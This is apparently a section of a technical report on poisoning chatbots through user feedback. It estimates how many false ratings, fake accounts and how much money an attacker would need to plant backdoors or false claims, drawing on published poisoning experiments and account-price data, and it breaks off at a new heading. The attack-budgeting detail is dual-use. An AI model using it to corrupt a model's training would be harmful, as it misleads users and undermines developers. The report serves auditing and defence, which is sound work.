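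The estimate assumes that the attackers' prompts enter the training set, which was plausible for an early service with few users but isn't for a popular chatbot that samples its prompts at random. Harbour answers 500 million prompts a quarter. If its company sampled 20,000 of them for reinforcement learning, an attacker who sent 10,000 prompts would place 0.4 of them in the set on average. To make up 1% of the set, the attacker would need to send about 5 million prompts, or use around 130,000 accounts at InstructGPT's average. Most users never click a thumbs button, so the same 10,000 submissions make up a share of Harbour's ratings about 200 times larger than their share of its prompts, which makes feedback the more exposed channel for a chatbot with many users.

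Chen and colleagues expect stronger chatbots to be harder targets, since a model such as ChatGPT refuses many of the prompts that the attack needs. They suggest that a company check its highest-scoring answers with several reward models and reject any answer that at least one model rates as harmful. This would make the attack harder because its prompts would have to get past all of them. The check would do little against Hillel and colleagues' attack, which rewards false statements that a toxicity filter would not flag.

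## Deciding whether honest ratings dilute an attack

An auditor has to scale up a published result to apply it to a production chatbot. In the main experiment by Hillel and colleagues, 200 false ratings made up 10% of the training set. If success depends on the share of false ratings, an attacker needs about 111,000 of them to reach 10% again when a company trains on a million honest ratings. This is more than 500 times the 200 that would still be enough if success depends on the number of false ratings instead.

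Evidence supports both rules. They conflict less than they seem to, because honest ratings on the attacked question dilute an attack far more than honest ratings on other questions do.

### Experiments that held the count fixed

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, because larger models normally get more text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set to plant a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a trigger.

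The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, which made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. It didn't work with 100. Halving or doubling the clean text for the two smaller sizes made little difference.

Souly and colleagues then resumed the training of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, and planted a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. But the attack needed more poisoned examples when they filled a larger part of each batch. The researchers suspect that a model has to go through a certain number of successive updates containing poison. If false ratings work the same way, an attacker who put them all into a single daily training round would waste some of them.

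Their fine-tuning experiments come closer to a feedback channel, because they start from a finished chatbot. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three kinds of example:

- harmless requests with ordinary answers
- harmful requests with refusals
- harmful requests with a trigger added, followed by harmful answers

They raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and ran each mixture five times. For a given number of poisoned examples, this increase barely changed the attack success rate. They found a similar result with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Its language-switching backdoor passed 80% success at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

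For Llama, the researchers fitted a formula to the attack success rate:

$$\text{success} = 0.86 \times N^{-0.86^{A}}$$

$N$ is the total number of training examples and $A$ is the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, 80% success takes about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and 34 in a set of 100,000. Extending it to ten million examples gives 36, but that set would be a hundred times larger than any the researchers tried. They warn that other equations could fit the same results. Their similar formula for GPT-3.5-turbo puts 80% success at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, well below the 50 to 90 that the runs needed. The formulas are therefore much more useful for estimating how slowly the required number grows than for estimating the number itself.

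Hillel and colleagues tested dilution in a set of multiple-choice runs, varying the false ratings from 0 to 1,000 and the ordinary examples from 0 to 10,000. With 1,000 false ratings, the model chose the false answer 85% of the time when there were 2,000 ordinary examples and 73% of the time when there were 10,000. The baselines were 26.75% and 32%, so the attack added 58 percentage points in the smaller dataset and 41 in the larger one.

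The poisoned share fell from 33% to 9% between those two runs. The gain would have dropped from 58 points to about 16 if it were proportional to that share, and stayed at 58 if it depended only on the number of poisoned examples. The actual gain was 41 points, which is closer to 58, but using five times as many ordinary examples still reduced the effect by about 30%.

The revised edition of the paper gives the ratio for the 73% result as one false rating to 100 ordinary examples. The first edition reports 1,000 false ratings and 10,000 ordinary examples in that run, a ratio of one to ten. At one to 100, the attacker would have needed only 100 false ratings. An auditor should use one to ten unless Hillel and colleagues publish figures that support one to 100.

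### Why more data can leave a false rating as strong as before

The count rule looks odd if we think of training as taking an average, but a company rarely trains that way. Suppose it makes one pass over its ratings in batches of fixed size $b$. The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the model moves at each update. The false ratings then change the chatbot's adjustable numbers $\theta$ by roughly

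$$\Delta\theta \approx -\frac{\eta}{b}\,A\,\bar g$$

where $\bar g$ is the average gradient of the loss on a false rating, meaning the direction and strength of its push. The number of honest ratings doesn't appear. Extra honest ratings add extra updates, but the update that contains a false rating stays the same size.

Now suppose the company always makes $T$ updates, however much data it has, and fills each batch at random. About $Tbp$ false ratings enter training, where $p$ is the poisoned share, and the change becomes

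$$\Delta\theta \approx -\eta\,T\,p\,\bar g$$

Here only the share of false ratings matters. The same is true if the company increases its batch size in proportion to its data and keeps the learning rate unchanged. Both equations are approximations, because a false rating changes the model less once the model has learned it, and common training algorithms rescale the gradients.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama in one pass with batches of 32, and Hillel and colleagues' standard setup used one pass with batches of 33. Their support for the count rule therefore comes partly from how they trained. But the experiments also show, as the equation can't, that a large amount of unrelated data doesn't erase the change during training.

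The learning rate matters as much as the equation suggests. When Souly and colleagues cut GPT-3.5-turbo's learning-rate setting from 16 to 1, the number of poisoned examples needed for the attack to succeed 80% of the time rose from 20 to 90. A count from an experiment is therefore only a guide for a company that uses a different learning rate.

Unrelated data can also erode an attack if enough of it comes after the poisoned examples. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed them with harmless data, the attack success rate eventually fell to nearly zero. A company that shuffles its ratings loses this protection within a round, but later rounds may still provide it.

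### Which honest ratings push back

In the Llama experiments, each dataset had as many refusals as poisoned examples. For example, a dataset with 50 harmful requests that contained the trigger also had 50 without it, each followed by a refusal. Only the amount of harmless data increased, so the poisoned share of the whole dataset fell sharply while the poisoned share of the harmful requests stayed at one half. The results are therefore equally consistent with the attack's success depending on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of closely related examples.

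Another experiment by Souly and colleagues favours the second explanation. They took two copies of GPT-3.5-turbo that they had backdoored to switch into German, one with 90 poisoned examples and the other with 180, each in a dataset of 10,000. They then trained both copies on German questions with English answers, which taught the opposite habit. Between 50 and 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and with 100 or more its success rate fell below 30%. It probably helped that this training came after the poisoning, but about a hundred relevant examples still weakened a backdoor that the nearly 10,000 ordinary English examples in each dataset had not prevented.

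An honest thumbs-up on a recipe makes that recipe more likely, but it affects the chatbot's answers about water filters only through whatever the two answers have in common. An honest thumbs-up on an accurate answer about water filters directly lowers the probability of the false claim, because raising the probability of one answer leaves less for the others.

Even honest ratings on the attacked topic counter the attack only weakly at first. Under KTO, a rating's average push at the start of training is proportional to $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability that the chatbot gives the false answer. If an attacker's prompt makes the chatbot choose at random between the true and false answers, $q$ is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.5. An honest user asks a plain question, which the chatbot might answer falsely 1% of the time. The formula then gives about 0.02, even if honest users always rate correctly,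 so a false rating starts out about 25 times as strong as an honest one.

Honest ratings counteract the attack more strongly as it succeeds. If training raises the chance of the false answer on plain questions from 1% to 30%, the same formula gives honest ratings an average push of 0.42 instead of 0.02, because ordinary answers are no longer nearly certain and honest users see more false ones to mark down. This makes it easier for an attacker to get a claim to appear occasionally than to make it dominate. The comparison also overstates the attack's effect, because a push on an unusual prompt carries over only partly to plain questions.

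Neither set of experiments tested this kind of resistance. The ordinary examples in *LLM Hypnosis* covered other subjects, and the model had already learned from them. A fair test would keep the false ratings fixed and add honest ratings on the attacked topic.

Souly and colleagues' attacker also had much more power than a chatbot user, because that attacker wrote the documents. They averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. A false rating might cover a single sentence that the chatbot wrote. Hillel and colleagues cite the constant-count result as making the threat they describe more urgent, and it does weaken the case for relying on a large dataset. But it doesn't show that 250 false ratings would have the same effect as 250 documents.

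### When false ratings outvote honest ones

A small calculation shows how honest ratings on the same question protect it. Suppose $n_q$ honest users compare answers A and B to one question, and a fraction $h$ of them prefer A. (The letter $h$ stood for a filter's survival rate earlier.) An attacker adds $a$ ratings for B. The majority moves to B when

$$(1-h)\,n_q + a > h\,n_q \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad a > n_q(2h-1)$$

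If 90 honest users split 80% to 20%, A has 72 ratings and B has 18. Fifty-four false ratings produce a tie at 72 each, and the 55th gives B the majority. The company's total number of ratings does not change this result. If it has a million honest ratings on other questions, the 55 false ones are only 0.0055% of the total, but B still has the majority on this question.

For the same number of honest ratings, an attacker needs more false ones when honest users agree. If all 90 honest users prefer A, the attacker needs 91 false ratings, but if they split evenly, one is enough.

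A majority doesn't guarantee that the chatbot changes its answer. A reward model trained to its lowest loss on these ratings sets the difference between the two scores to the logarithm of the ratio of votes:

$$R(A) - R(B) = \log\frac{h\,n_q}{(1-h)\,n_q + a}$$

Before the attack the difference is $\log(72/18) = 1.39$. With 55 false ratings it is $\log(72/73) = -0.01$, so B ranks higher, but by too little to change much in reinforcement learning. To make the reward model score B as far above A as it used to score A above B, the attacker needs 270 false ratings, which bring B's total to 288.

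Under DPO, the false ratings must also overcome the chatbot's existing preference. If the original chatbot was 100 times more likely to give A than B, and the company trains with $\beta = 0.1$, B needs $100^{0.1} = 1.58$ times as many ratings as A to become equally likely. That takes 97 false ratings. The majority condition gives 55, so an auditor who used only that condition would underestimate this attacker's budget by almost half.

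These figures assume that the question is isolated and that training reaches the lowest loss. In practice, ratings on similar questions affect each other, and a company often stops training earlier. The calculation also assumes that honest users see both answers. If the chatbot almost never gives the false one, honest users can seldom compare the two, so they counter the attack mainly through thumbs-up ratings on ordinary answers.

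### What random sampling changes

Random sampling shrinks the poisoned count but leaves the share unchanged. For Harbour, where half of the attacker's 10,000 false ratings get past the filters, the figures are:

| Sampling fraction $s$ | Honest ratings in training | Honest ratings on water filters | False ratings in training | Poisoned share | Submissions needed to place 200 false ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
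| 1 | 2,000,000 | 400 | 5,000 | 0.25% | 400 |
| 0.05 | 100,000 | 20 | 250 | 0.25% | 8,000 |
| 0.005 | 10,000 | 2 | 25 | 0.25% | 80,000 |

If an attack needs 200 false ratings in the training set, sampling 0.5% of ratings instead of 5% raises the number the attacker must submit from about 4,000 to about 40,000. Sampling doesn't hinder an attack that needs false ratings to make up a certain share of the training set. It also discards honest ratings, leaving the company with less data to train on.

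If a company keeps its training set at a fixed size, more honest traffic lowers both the share and the number of false ratings in the set, so it dilutes the attack under either rule. The two rules still give different answers when an auditor applies a result from an experiment with a smaller dataset.

On questions with few ratings, sampling also makes the outcome depend on chance. Take the 90 honest users again and suppose the company samples 5% of the ratings. With no attack, answer B still gets more sampled ratings than A about 5% of the time, because the sample is so small. An attacker who adds 20 false ratings, far short of the 55 needed for a majority, raises that chance to about 16%. If the company draws a new sample for each of several training rounds, B would probably win at least one. An auditor should therefore treat the majority threshold on a rarely rated question as a rough guide.

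### What the proofs about minimal attacks establish

The strongest support for the share rule is theoretical. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* describes a 2025 proof by Nika and colleagues that the number of comparisons an attacker must add to a dataset grows in proportion to its original size. An attacker who adds comparisons resembles an outside user more closely than one who changes existing labels. Rando and Tramèr's second-epoch result also pointed towards the share rule, and Fu and colleagues fitted their *PoisonBench* results to it, but neither experiment kept the number of false ratings fixed while adding honest data.

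*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* itself asks how few labels an attacker must flip in an existing dataset. It studies DPO on a simplified chatbot, called log-linear, in which every answer has a fixed list of features and training only adjusts the weight on each one. Flipping a label in this model shifts the gradient of the total loss by a fixed amount, whatever state the model is in. The shift has a length of at most $2\beta$, so the number of flips $K$ must satisfy

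$$K \geq \frac{\lVert g^\dagger \rVert}{2\beta}$$

The vector $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the unpoisoned loss at the attacker's target. Its length $\lVert g^\dagger \rVert$ measures how strongly the existing data would pull the model away from that target, a pull the attacker has to cancel.

The bound helps reconcile the two rules. If the company collects a second copy of every honest rating, the pull and the minimum number of flips both roughly double, as the share rule predicts. If it collects more ratings only on questions where the attacker's target agrees with honest users, those ratings add almost nothing to the pull, so the minimum stays about the same, as the count rule predicts. The 2025 proof is about growth of the whole dataset, so it doesn't contradict experiments that added only unrelated data.

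The direction of each flip also matters. Suppose the pull is 30 times as long as the largest shift from one flip. If every flip pushes in exactly the right direction, 30 flips may be enough. If all the shifts are at right angles to each other, the attacker needs at least 900. If the similarity between any two shifts is at most 0.2, where 1 means identical directions, the attacker needs at least 66. A varied dataset can therefore increase the number of flips an attack needs, because few of its labels push the same way.

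The paper's attack algorithms recovered small sets of flips that the researchers had planted in a public dataset, such as 7 among 50 comparisons. These tests show that an attacker with the full dataset can find a useful set of flips when one exists, but not how often one exists for a real chatbot, whose gradients don't shift by fixed amounts.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* shows how to reduce the number of labels that a working attack has to change. It proves that, when a reward model has fixed features, finding the smallest label change with the same effect is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve. If a dataset has many more comparisons than the reward model has features, many different sets of labels lead to the same reward model, so the attacker can choose the set that requires the fewest changes. In artificial data, this method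 reduced the number of changes once there were about five times as many comparisons as features.

The researchers then reduced the number of flips in an attack that had flipped 5% of labels to make answers longer. Their method removed 8% to 13% of the flips, depending on the model, on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons, and 20% to 30% on one of about 161,000. Removing flips also weakened the attack. For Phi-3.5-mini, a small open model, removing 30% of them on the larger dataset cut the increase in answer length from 55% to 27%. The smaller attacks still flipped 3.5% to 4.6% of the labels, which is thousands of ratings, so this method doesn't support the claim that a small, fixed number of false ratings is enough.

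The proof's assumptions favour the attacker. It assumes that the company trains the reward model to its best possible fit, and that the attacker sees the labelled dataset, knows the reward model's features, and can adjust the probability of each label by any amount. An outside user has none of this access. For attacks by such a user, both papers offer a way to think about opposing data, but no number that an auditor can use as an attacker's budget.

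### Choosing the rule from the attacker's goal

A successful attack has to meet two conditions. The training set must contain enough false ratings to teach the behaviour at all, and they must outweigh the honest ratings that oppose it. For an attack on a single question, an auditor can combine the conditions as

$$A \geq \max\big(A_0,\; s\,n_q(2h-1)\big)$$

where $A_0$ is the smallest poisoned count that has worked in a comparable experiment with little opposition. The second term is the majority threshold after sampling, which an attacker must slightly exceed. It should be higher if the chatbot starts with a strong preference for the honest answer, as in the DPO example.

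Suppose $A_0$ is 200. At Harbour, about 20 honest ratings on water filters reach training, so 21 false ones would outnumber them even if honest users all agreed. The attacker still needs 200, and more honest ratings on other subjects won't raise that number. On a popular question with 10,000 honest ratings in training, split 80% to 20%, the attacker needs more than 6,000 false ratings to put the minority side ahead, so the share of ratings on that question sets the budget.

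The table applies the same reasoning to other goals.

| Attacker's goal | Honest ratings that oppose it | Rule to use |
|---|---|---|
| A backdoor with a rare trigger | Almost none | Poisoned count |
| A claim about an obscure topic | Few | Poisoned count, after checking that false ratings outnumber the opposing ones |
| A claim on a popular question | Ratings on that question | Share of the ratings on that question |
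| A slanted description of a company or person | Ratings on every topic where the subject comes up | Share of the ratings on those topics |
| A change in general style, or worse answers overall | Most ratings | Share of the whole training set |

The table has two exceptions, which depend on how the company trains its chatbot. If the company makes a fixed number of updates, the auditor should use the poisoned share for every goal, because extra honest ratings then reduce how many false ones the model is trained on. If the company trains through a reward model, the poisoned share is the safer guide for a backdoor, because Rando and Tramèr had to poison 5% of the data for theirs to reach the finished chatbot.

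An auditor outside the company often won't know either feature, so it is sensible to calculate the budget under both rules, report both figures, and plan defences around the lower one.

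## Working out the ratings, accounts and money needed

To turn a target into an attacker budget, an auditor solves the earlier formulas for $a$, the number of false ratings the attacker must submit. If success depends on the poisoned share $p$, the steps are

$$p = \frac{fa}{n+fa} \;\Longrightarrow\; pn = fa(1-p) \;\Longrightarrow\; a = \frac{pn}{f(1-p)}$$

If success depends on the poisoned count $A$, then $A = sfa$ gives

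$$a = \frac{A}{sf}$$

As before, users submit $n$ honest ratings for the round, a fraction $s$ of them reaches training, and $f$ is the ratio of a false rating's chance of passing the filters to an honest one's. If each account submits $m$ ratings, the attacker needs $\lceil a/m \rceil$ accounts under either rule.

An auditor who knows only how many ratings users submit can use the share formula, which doesn't contain $s$, but not the count formula, which requires $s$ instead of $n$.

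### A small service and a large one

Suppose a small chatbot service collects 50,000 honest ratings per round and trains on all of them, while a large one collects 10 million and trains on a sample of 1 million. For both, assume $m = 20$ and $f = 1$, which means the filters treat false and honest ratings alike.

The targets come from the experiments. Rando and Tramèr corrupted reward models by poisoning 0.5% of the data and chatbots by poisoning 5%. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with 250 documents, and Hillel and colleagues used up to 1,000 false ratings in their multiple-choice tests. No one has shown that reaching any of these targets would be enough to corrupt a production chatbot.

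| Target | Small service: false ratings | Small service: accounts | Large service: false ratings | Large service: accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of the training set | 251 | 13 | 50,251 | 2,513 |
| 5% of the training set | 2,632 | 132 | 526,316 | 26,316 |
| 250 in the training set | 250 | 13 | 2,500 | 125 |
| 1,000 in the training set | 1,000 | 50 | 10,000 | 500 |

The exact figures make the arithmetic easy to check, but the inputs are too rough to justify more than one significant figure in an audit.

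For the small service, the two rules give nearly the same results at the lower targets, because 250 is 0.5% of 50,000, but their results differ by a factor of 2.6 at the higher targets. The service's auditor doesn't have to choose between the rules yet, because every target in the table takes at most a few thousand ratings and 132 accounts.

For the large service, the estimate depends far more on the choice of rule and target than on anything else. Reaching 0.5% takes 20 times as many false ratings as placing 250 in the training set, and reaching 5% takes about 210 times as many.

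Dividing one formula by the other shows when the choice matters:

$$\frac{a_{\text{share}}}{a_{\text{count}}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{sn}{A}$$

The filter term $f$ cancels, which leaves the number of honest ratings in the training set, $sn$. The 0.5% and 250 targets require the same number of submissions when $sn$ is 49,750. The 0.5% target requires about twice as many submissions as the 250 target when $sn$ is 100,000, and about 200 times as many when it is 10 million, the two ends of the range suggested earlier for large chatbots.

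One patient person could reach some of the targets in the table. Someone who gives 20 ratings a day from an account with no cap would submit 250 in 13 days, 2,500 in about four months and 50,251 in almost seven years.

### A service that retrains every five hours

Suppose a chatbot company retrained on thumbs ratings every five hours, as Cursor can with its coding agent, Composer. If it received the large service's 10 million honest ratings evenly over 90 days and trained on each one once, it would run 432 rounds with about 23,000 honest ratings each. The values $f = 1$ and $m = 20$ stay the same.

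| Target for a single round | False ratings | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of the training set | 116 | 6 |
| 5% of the training set | 1,211 | 61 |
| 250 in the training set | 250 | 13 |
| 1,000 in the training set | 1,000 | 50 |

An attacker can supply 0.5% of the ratings in one round with 116 false ratings, compared with 50,251 when the company trains once a quarter. But keeping that share for all 432 rounds takes about 50,000 ratings, almost the same as with quarterly training.

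The count rule is harder to apply here, because no experiment shows whether false ratings add up across rounds. If they add up fully, 250 over the whole quarter might be enough. If each round needs its own 250, the total is 108,000. Honest users' reactions between rounds would probably undo some of the effect, so 250 is best treated as a lower limit.

The period covered by the company's cap on ratings also matters more when it retrains often. If each account may give 20 ratings per round, the same six accounts can supply 0.5% of every round by each giving 96 ratings a day. With a cap of 20 per quarter, the attacker needs about 2,500 accounts to supply that share. A company that starts retraining more often should therefore set the cap per week or per month, not per round.

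Composer itself learns from what programmers do, which takes more work to fake than a click. Jackson and colleagues measure whether an agent's edit stays in the codebase and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. To fake the first, an attacker has to run a coding session and keep the edit. Jackson and colleagues also expect feedback to become rarer as agents take on longer tasks. This would reduce $n$, but each false reaction would take longer to produce.

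One round probably changes such a model very little. In live comparisons of Composer 1.5, training on user reactions increased the persistence of edits by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13%. Cursor doesn't say how many rounds this took. If the reactions of all its users produce changes of this size, then falsifying 0.5% of the reactions in one round is unlikely to have a visible effect, unless the false reactions concern something that few honest users react to.

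### Which unknown matters most

For the large service, the table varies one or two inputs at a time from starting values of $f = 1$, $m = 20$ and $s = 0.1$.

| Inputs | 0.5% target: false ratings | 0.5% target: accounts | 250 target: false ratings | 250 target: accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 50,251 | 2,513 | 2,500 | 125 |
| $f = 0.5$ | 100,503 | 5,026 | 5,000 | 250 |
| $f = 0.1$ | 502,513 | 25,126 | 25,000 | 1,250 |
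| $m = 5$ | 50,251 | 10,051 | 2,500 | 500 |
| $m = 200$ | 50,251 | 252 | 2,500 | 13 |
| $s = 1$ | 50,251 | 2,513 | 250 | 13 |
| $s = 0.01$ | 50,251 | 2,513 | 25,000 | 1,250 |
| $f = 0.1$ and $m = 5$ | 502,513 | 100,503 | 25,000 | 5,000 |

Under the count rule, $s$ is the biggest unknown for an auditor outside the company. A company with 10 million ratings might train on all of them or on only 1%, which changes the attacker's budget by a factor of 100. The share rule avoids this problem but requires a good estimate of $n$, which companies don't publish either.

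An auditor inside the company can look up $s$ and any cap on $m$. That leaves $f$ as the main unknown, because the company can count the false ratings it caught but not the ones it missed. It makes sense to calculate the budget with $f = 1$ first, and then to credit the filter only with the catch rate measured in tests.

A filter that removes 90% of false ratings and no honest ones sets $f$ to 0.1, which multiplies the budget by ten under either rule. Real filters also remove honest ratings. If this one removes 30% of them, $f$ is $0.1/0.7$, or about 0.14. Under the share rule, the budget then rises only sevenfold, to about 352,000 ratings for the 0.5% target, because fewer honest ratings remain to dilute the false ones.

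Under the count rule, the number of submissions needed depends on how the company handles the lost honest ratings. If it accepts a smaller training set, $s$ falls from 0.1 to 0.07 and the attacker needs 25,000 submissions for the 250 target, ten times the original number. If it samples more heavily to restore the honest ratings to a million, the attacker needs 17,500.

A cap on ratings per account increases the number of accounts an attacker needs, but not the number of false ratings. One account could submit all 2,500 if there were no cap, while a cap of five would require 500 accounts. At the click rates assumed earlier for ChatGPT, the average user gives between 0.3 and 1.9 ratings a quarter, so a cap of five might exclude few honest ratings. But a small group of users may rate far more often than the average, and a company should check how many ratings they supply before it sets the cap.

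The effects of the cap and the filter multiply. With $f = 0.1$ and $m = 5$, the attacker needs 40 times as many accounts as at the starting values. How much this hinders the attacker depends on the price of an account.

### What accounts cost

The attacker pays for accounts and for the work of rating:

$$C = \left\lceil \frac{a}{m} \right\rceil C_{\text{account}} + a\,C_{\text{rating}}$$

$C_{\text{account}}$ is the price of one account that works, and $C_{\text{rating}}$ is the cost of writing one prompt, reading the answer and clicking.

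The best public price data come from the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which covers more than 500 platforms and tracks what vendors charge for the text-message check that many platforms require of a new account. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports that in the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. Global averages for most of the big platforms it lists were between $0.08 and $0.12, while WhatsApp and Telegram cost about a dollar.

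| Accounts | At $0.08 each | At $0.26 each | At $4.93 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | $1 | $3 | $64 |
| 125 | $10 | $33 | $616 |
| 500 | $40 | $130 | $2,465 |
| 2,513 | $201 | $653 | $12,389 |
| 26,316 | $2,105 | $6,842 | $129,738 |

Many purchased verifications fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts worked with one large provider and over 90% with another. At a 21% success rate, a working verification costs nearly five times the listed price. Prices also rise with demand. In the 30 days before national elections, the average price rose by 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, so a very large order might itself raise prices.

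According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, users no longer need to verify a phone number to open an account or use ChatGPT, though developers do to get their first API key. The index is therefore only a rough guide to the price of a ChatGPT account. The real price could be lower because attackers don't have to buy a text message, or higher if OpenAI's other checks close most fake accounts quickly.

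The index also prices new accounts, so it understates the cost if a company uses ratings only from accounts that are several months old.

The price of fake social media comments gives a rough estimate of what the work would cost. A 2022 study by one of the Cambridge researchers found that about ten euros bought 200 fake comments on a typical post, or about five cents each. The same amount bought 90,000 fake views, but a rating takes a prompt and a click, so it is closer to a comment. At five cents per rating, the large service's 2,500 false ratings would cost $125, its 50,251 about $2,500 and its 526,316 about $26,000. The price of a comment probably already includes the use of an account, so adding the full cost of accounts would count some of it twice.

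On these figures, cost alone wouldn't stop a marketing firm, even at the 5% target. A chatbot company can do more to stop one by making accounts expensive. The same 2,513 accounts cost 19 times as much at Japan's average price as at the US average, and the Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to SIM costs and photo ID rules.

### How many accounts attackers have held

Low prices don't prove that anyone can keep thousands of accounts running on a chatbot. The best evidence that some organisations can do so comes from distillation attacks, in which attackers used fake accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them, rather than to rate answers.

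Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges to three Chinese AI companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) adds newer cases, and the table combines the two.

| Operation, according to Anthropic | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together, reported in February 2026 | About 24,000 | Over 16 million |
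| One network reselling access | Over 20,000 at once | Not given |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million a day |
| Moonshot, over ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 |
| Zhipu, over ten days | 273 | About 770,000 |

Alibaba also had a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts and switched to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first. Eastland's June 2026 Bloomberg report, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*, describes a letter in which Anthropic reported a higher total of almost 25,000 Alibaba accounts, with 28.8 million exchanges between April and June. That total probably includes every account used over those months, while the September figures cover accounts in use at the same time. All these numbers come from Anthropic, which has been pressing the US government to act against distillation. Alibaba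 had no comment for Bloomberg.

Even the smallest of these operations had more than twice the 125 accounts needed to place 250 false ratings in the large service's training set. Moonshot's 5,380 accounts are at least twice the number needed for the 0.5% target. Only the 5% target, at 26,316 accounts, slightly exceeds every figure in the table. Influence campaigns on social media can also be large. The Cambridge researchers cite a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to hold automated conversations.

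Accounts used for distillation can't always be used to give ratings, though. The networks that Anthropic describes spread their traffic across its API and other companies' cloud platforms, and AI companies generally don't train on business data by default. An attacker who wants to submit false ratings needs accounts with rating buttons, and the company has to keep those ratings until training.

Anthropic detected these campaigns partly because they were so large and repetitive. It describes variations on one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. A campaign of 2,500 ratings is about 6,000 times smaller than the 16 million exchanges in the February report, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a system built to catch distillation would also catch false ratings. A filter for false ratings needs a separate test and its own value of $f$.

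Anthropic also asks some suspicious accounts to verify their identity and bans those that don't. This raises the price of an account, but it protects the model only if Anthropic deletes the banned account's ratings before training, while it can still tell which ratings came from that account.

### Completing the estimate for Harbour

The threat model for Harbour used 10,000 false ratings as a trial figure. Its attacker wants the false claim to appear in at least 30% of answers. In the closest published result, Hillel and colleagues reached 16% with 5,000 false ratings among 10,000 examples.

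Few honest ratings concern water filters, which favours the count rule. With $s = 0.05$ and $f = 0.5$, placing 5,000 false ratings in the training set takes

$$a = \frac{5{,}000}{0.05 \times 0.5} = 200{,}000$$

At 50 ratings per account, the attacker would need 4,000 accounts, which would cost $320 to about $19,700 at the Cambridge index's prices. If the experiment's result depended on the poisoned share of 50%, the attacker would need 4 million ratings and 80,000 accounts.

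The trial figure was therefore at least 20 times too low, and even 200,000 ratings correspond to an experiment that reached only about half of the attacker's goal. The budget also depends on $f$, which is uncertain. Under the count rule, it is 100,000 ratings if the filters catch nothing and a million if $f$ is 0.1.

An attack of this size would also be easy to detect. Harbour normally receives about 400 usable honest ratings on water filters in a quarter, and the attacker would add 200,000. A company that counted ratings by topic would notice the 500-fold jump even if its other checks missed the attack. Such counts may be one of the cheapest defences for obscure topics.

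The estimate would be very different if the attacker wanted a small change to something Harbour already writes, like the insecure code in Hillel and colleagues' experiment. That attack used 200 or 2,000 false ratings, depending on the edition of the paper. At Harbour's values of $s$ and $f$, the attacker would have to submit 8,000 or 80,000 false ratings, from 160 or 1,600 accounts.

### Common errors in estimates

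Using the number of users as $n$ is the mistake that most overestimates how many false ratings an attacker needs. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, and 0.5% of that is about 3.5 million. If the company collected 10 million honest ratings for a round, the attacker would need 50,251 false ratings under the share rule, about 70 times fewer.

Some estimates are too low because they apply a result for a reward model to the chatbot. For the large service, using Rando and Tramèr's 0.5% figure for the reward model instead of their 5% figure for the chatbot gives a budget of about 50,000 ratings rather than more than 500,000.

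Auditors can also easily confuse the number of ratings an attacker submits with the number that reach training. To make up 0.5% of the large service's training set, about 5,025 false ratings must be in it alongside a million honest ones. The company samples only a tenth of the ratings it receives ($s = 0.1$), so the attacker's budget is 5,025 divided by $s$, or about 50,250 submitted ratings.

Ignoring the topic can distort an estimate either way. For a claim about one question, dividing the earlier two-part condition by $sf$ gives the number of submissions:

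$$a \geq \max\left(\frac{A_0}{sf},\; \frac{n_q(2h-1)}{f}\right)$$

If the smallest workable count at the large service is $A_0 = 250$, the attacker's budget for a question depends on $n_q$, the number of honest ratings on it, and $h$, the fraction of those favouring the honest answer. For a question with 200 honest ratings, the attacker needs 2,500 submissions to place 250 in training, which far outnumber the honest ratings even if those all agree. For a question with 200,000 honest ratings, split 80% to 20% in favour of the honest answer, the attacker needs more than 120,000 submissions to win a majority. An auditor who used 2,500 for the popular question would underestimate the budget by a factor of 48, while one who used the 0.5% share for the obscure question would overestimate it by a factor of 20.

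The formulas give averages, so an attacker who submits 2,500 ratings to the large service will place fewer than 250 about half the time. To be 95% sure of placing at least 250, the attacker has to submit about 2,760. This 10% margin is small compared with the other uncertainties, but the percentage needed is larger when the expected count is small.

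## Checking the estimate against systems that users did move

The budgets so far come from experiments and arithmetic. Live systems provide a partial check, because users have changed some by accident and attacked others. The companies' accounts of these cases leave out the figures needed to recalculate a budget, but they help show which changes require a large share of the ratings and how quickly a company notices.

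### GPT-4o and a preference that honest users shared

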